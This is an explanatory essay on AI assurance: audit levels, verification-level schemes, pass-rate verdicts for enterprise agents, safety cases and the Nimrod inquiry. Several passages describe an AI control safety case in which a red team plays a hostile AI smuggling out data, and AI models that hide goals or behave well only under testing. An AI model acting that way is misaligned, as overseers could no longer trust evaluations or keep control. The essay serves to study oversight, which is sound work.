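Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor can assess part of a company's work correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion about the company as a whole. The auditor might approve the company's best-known product without examining a riskier internal model. After the audit, the company might give the model a new tool or loosen a filter. A model that refuses a harmful request in one chat might still help when an agent splits the task into several steps. A company could also protect its public service well but store its models so insecurely that a thief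 could take them and run them without safeguards.

All four mistakes involve taking a finding to cover more than it does, as when the engineer reads "proven" as "safe". Brundage and colleagues therefore want each certificate to name the model version, safety settings and method of deployment, and to lapse automatically after an important change. They think some findings could become misleading within days or weeks. There is no consensus yet on how big a change must be to count as important.

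The paper also warns that a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one, and that the auditor may fear losing future work even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. It notes that AAL-1 engagements wouldn't qualify as audits by some other industries' standards. It calls for an oversight body like the one that inspects American financial auditors. This body could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first.

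Such repeats would show how often two auditors reach the same conclusion. Over time, researchers could also count how often companies with clean reports at each level turned out to have serious problems. Until then, the levels have no known error rates. Brundage and colleagues call them preliminary sketches. The early pilots at AAL-1 tested the audits, not how investors or officials read the results.

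### Grading the checker

An overseer may also want to know how good the checking method is. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) proposes Verification Autonomy Levels, which classify a method by where its standard of correctness comes from and what a pass guarantees.

| Level | Source of the standard | What a pass guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The AI's own declaration | Nothing |
| L1 | Fixed rules derived from the problem or the code | The output matches the rules |
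| L2 | An independent source of truth, such as a known answer or a measurement | The proposed answer is correct |
| L3 | One property, stated so that a formal system can decide it | Nothing was missed for that property |
| L4 | A formal system that covers a whole field | Nothing was missed in that field |
| L5 | A system that covers every possible property | Impossible to achieve |

The important step is from L2 to L3. In one of Yin's mathematical examples, an AI gave only 2 as the answer to a problem whose solutions were 0 and 2. Substituting 2 into the problem confirmed that it worked, so the answer passed the L2 check. Substitution can't reveal a missing answer, however many candidates it tests. An L3 check exposes the omission by working out the complete set of answers and comparing it with the AI's.

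In the engineer's queue, comparing a script's output with known correct results is an L2 check, and a proof that covers every input is at least L3. But if the agent wrote the specification itself, Yin's scheme assigns L0 to the claim that the specification is the right one. One system can therefore have different levels for different claims. Yin thinks that open-ended factual questions, such as most medical diagnoses, can't get beyond L2, because no formal system contains all the relevant facts.

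Yin stresses that a level doesn't measure reliability. For example, Yin puts NeMo Guardrails, a set of safety checks from the chipmaker NVIDIA, at L0 because the checks rely on an AI's judgement. In a small test, the input check stopped every attack and the output check stopped none. An overseer who knew only that both were L0 couldn't have predicted either result, and would still need an error rate to decide what to review.

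A system built around good checks can also make an AI's answers less accurate. On 20 mathematics problems, Yin's system of step-by-step checks got between 13 and 16 right in three runs, while the same AI without the system got all 20 right each time. The problems were too easy to show any gain in accuracy, and the system did worse mainly because the AI divided them up badly.

Yin intends the levels as a checklist for people choosing AI products. Once they have answered the questions about the method, the last step is automatic, but answering the questions is difficult. With refined instructions, AI raters agreed well with one another, scoring 0.77 to 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed much less with Yin, scoring about 0.43 to 0.55. Independent human raters haven't tried the scheme, so it isn't clear whether two buyers would give the same product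 the same grade.

### Approved, conditional or rejected

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a framework that gives agents in regulated businesses, such as banks and hospitals, a verdict that leads directly to action. Software generates test scenarios from a structured description of the industry's rules, and an AI judge marks the agent's responses. An agent that passes at least 95% of the scenarios is "approved", one that passes at least 80% is "conditional", and the rest are "rejected".

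In the proposed design, approved agents can go straight into use, and the software blocks rejected ones. A person with the right authority has to review conditional agents before deployment. This has the same form as the two-threshold rule for accepting, checking or rejecting the agent's scripts, and it concentrates human attention on the conditional agents. The thresholds have to come from error rates and losses, but Tuan and Sanyal call theirs illustrative and say they haven't calibrated them against failures in real use. No agent in their pilot reached 95%.

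The pilot used sets of 30 scenarios, so an agent would have to pass at least 29 to reach 95%. An agent that would pass 90% of all such scenarios has about an 18% chance of doing so by luck, and one that would pass 97% has about a 23% chance of falling short. A longer test would better distinguish the two agents.

The pass rate also weights every failure equally. An agent that failed every test on international sanctions could be approved if those tests made up less than 5% of the total. Tuan and Sanyal describe an agent at a Vietnamese bank that handled 27 new customers correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a faulty rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. If there were 29 cases in all, its pass rate was 93%. A "Conditional" verdict would then be useful only if the reviewer looked at which cases had failed.

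Even a perfect score could leave a lot untested. A certificate is supposed to require tests of at least 95% of the applicable rules, but in the pilot, Tuan and Sanyal's method covered only 48.3% of a 125-item checklist. That was better than the 33.1% from a method based on imaginary users, but not significantly better than asking an AI to write tests for the agent's role and industry. With the main AI model, their tests caught only 40% of planted faults when run. Tuan founded the company that develops the platform, so independent replication would be especially useful, though the paper reports the unfavourable results.

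*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes a verification scale for agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent can load. The scale runs from "unverified" to "formal", and better-verified skills would need less human approval.

### From a verdict to an argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Unlike a label, which gives the overseer only a conclusion, a safety case also gives the reasons, so the overseer can look for flaws in them.

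Suppose a company wants to let the agent run its scripts without approval. In its safety case, the company might claim that no script can write outside its folder, that backups can restore anything inside the folder, and that the agent can't make payments. A colleague who knows that the backups have been failing could reject the case without understanding the proofs. If the colleague saw only the label "proven", they would have no specific claim to object to. But nobody could read a safety case for each of 1,000 scripts in a morning, so safety cases and labels are useful for different decisions.

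Two papers from 2024 did much to bring safety cases into the debate about advanced AI. *Safety Cases*, by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, sets out four kinds of argument a developer could make: the AI can't cause a catastrophe, control measures would prevent one, the AI is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI*, by Buhl, Sett and colleagues, explains that a case needs an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope.

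Korbak, Clymer and colleagues developed the second kind of argument in *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), using a hypothetical agent inside an AI company that might try to smuggle out data. A team of people plays the part of a hostile AI, and the company uses the team's success rate to estimate the risk. The company has to show that the team is as good at smuggling as the AI would be, that the controls work as well in real use as in the test, and that its estimate is cautious. It doesn't have to show that the AI has good intentions.

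An audit level can indicate how thoroughly an outsider has checked a company's safety case. In the scheme of Brundage and colleagues, an AAL-2 auditor verifies most or all aspects of the safety case, and an AAL-3 auditor verifies every important part.

### Confidence in a safety case

In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed the Assurance 2.0 approach, argue against giving each safety case a single confidence score. They assess a case from three perspectives instead.

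The first is how well the case supports its conclusion. Its claims have to follow logically from one another, and the evidence has to be strong enough. One way to judge the strength of the evidence is to ask, as with the browser padlock, how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A test that nearly all unsafe agents also pass is weak evidence of safety.

The second perspective is what could be wrong with the case. Developers look for "defeaters", specific reasons a claim might be false, and record how they answered each one. The third is the doubts that remain. Some can't be resolved, and Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to accept these deliberately and write them down.

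Probabilities can still help with the first perspective. In a logically valid argument, the doubt about the conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts about the premises. If ten premises are each 99% certain, the conclusion is at least 90% certain. If they are each 95% certain, the guaranteed minimum falls to 50%, though the actual certainty may be higher. A long argument built from claims that look fairly safe can therefore support much less confidence than a reader might expect.

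### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but the Nimrod Review (2009), an official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case was full of errors and missed the key dangers. The people responsible had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The contractor handed over its work with about 40% of the hazards still "open" and another 30% "unclassified".

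Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases invite bias, because people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. Traditional hazard analysis gives engineers the opposite task of finding ways a system could cause harm. Leveson also points out that there is little evidence that safety cases make systems safer.

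Defenders of safety cases have mostly responded to criticism by changing how people write and review them. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter documents called "risk cases" instead of abandoning the method. Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators also hear from a second team arguing that the AI is dangerous. The search for defeaters in Assurance 2.0 has a similar purpose.

A separate team seems more promising than a list of defeaters written by the developer, who could choose weak objections and answer them all. But independence isn't enough, since the Nimrod project had an outside adviser that the inquiry found too compliant. One disaster can't show how often safety cases fail, and Leveson's complaint about missing evidence applies to these remedies too. Researchers could test the remedies by planting errors in safety cases and counting how many each method of review finds.

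### Can tests show that a danger is absent?

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that for some claims about AI, the usual evidence would be inadequate even if everyone used it well, without confirmation bias.

Most safety tests observe an AI's behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such tests can show that an AI has a certain ability or gives biased answers. They are concerned about claims that something is absent, such as hidden goals. Behavioural tests can't distinguish an AI without a hidden goal from one that has a hidden goal but behaves well during testing. Seth and Sankarapu argue that governments increasingly expect evidence for such claims of absence, and that outside evaluators lack the access to check them.

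If an AI hides its goal perfectly, a test provides no evidence, because the result is equally likely whether or not the goal exists. If the AI hides it imperfectly, a clean result provides some evidence that there is no hidden goal, as a clean audit report does for a company's accounts. For example, if there is a 10% chance that an AI has a hidden goal, and testers would notice 90% of such goals, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1.1%. Testers can estimate their success rate by training AIs to have hidden goals and counting how many they find, though a goal that arose naturally might be harder to spot.

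Looking inside the AI has a similar limitation. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which "probes", simple programs that read a model's internal activity, caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If only one response in 1,000 is deceptive, about 10 of every 11 flags will be false. They also cite an exercise in which teams with interpretability tools were better at finding a hidden objective than a team without access to the data, but the data may explain part of that advantage.

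Seth and Sankarapu know that internal evidence can mislead, so they propose a voluntary trial that combines three kinds of it. An independent evaluator would repeat the developer's probe, disable the parts of the model that seem responsible for a behaviour, and compare the model before and after safety training. They think the simpler parts of the trial are feasible for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the whole procedure is not yet feasible for the largest models. If the trial fails, they want governments to narrow the claims they ask developers to support.

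It is less clear that regulators now require proof that an AI system has no hidden goals. Seth and Sankarapu compare 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, but checked only four against the original text. They also distinguish what a law accepts from what an outsider could verify. Brundage and colleagues consider the existing rules much less demanding. They say companies generally need only some kind of safety and security policy, and that few rules set substantive standards.

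The argument is therefore stronger as a warning about labels than as a description of the law. "No hidden goals" would be a bad label for clean results on behavioural tests. An auditor could defend a longer verdict, such as "testers found no hidden goal using methods that had found eight of ten planted ones". A company could also avoid claiming that its AI has no hidden goals by using a control argument like the one by Korbak and colleagues, provided the controls would hold even if the AI were hostile.

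### Outside audits in the United States

More people will soon have to interpret such verdicts. On 3 December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on deadlines with the Trump administration's AI task force. According to Stan (2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), each company has to hire an external auditor by 31 December, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a plan for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

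These pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could keep the December promise by signing a contract. The auditor may also start before the minimum standards exist. A review like AAL-1 could produce a verdict within weeks, but one like AAL-2 would take months, so even an auditor who started on 1 January would probably have little to report before spring.

The published commitment is to hire an external auditor, but it does not specify a level of assurance. "Externally audited" could describe anything from three weeks of queries to a long investigation with access to staff and internal records. Readers could not tell from the label which of the four tiers distinguished by Brundage and colleagues applied.

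An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's law already requires published safety frameworks and incident reports, and New York's will from January 2027. An annual audit is better suited to slow-changing matters, such as who can approve a release, than to a model's behaviour, because the company may replace the model several times before the next audit.

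Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to the company's board and senior executives, and in some cases to regulators. The public would get a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. An insurer or hospital with only the summary would need it to state the level of assurance, the systems covered, the audit date and the changes that would make the assurance lapse.
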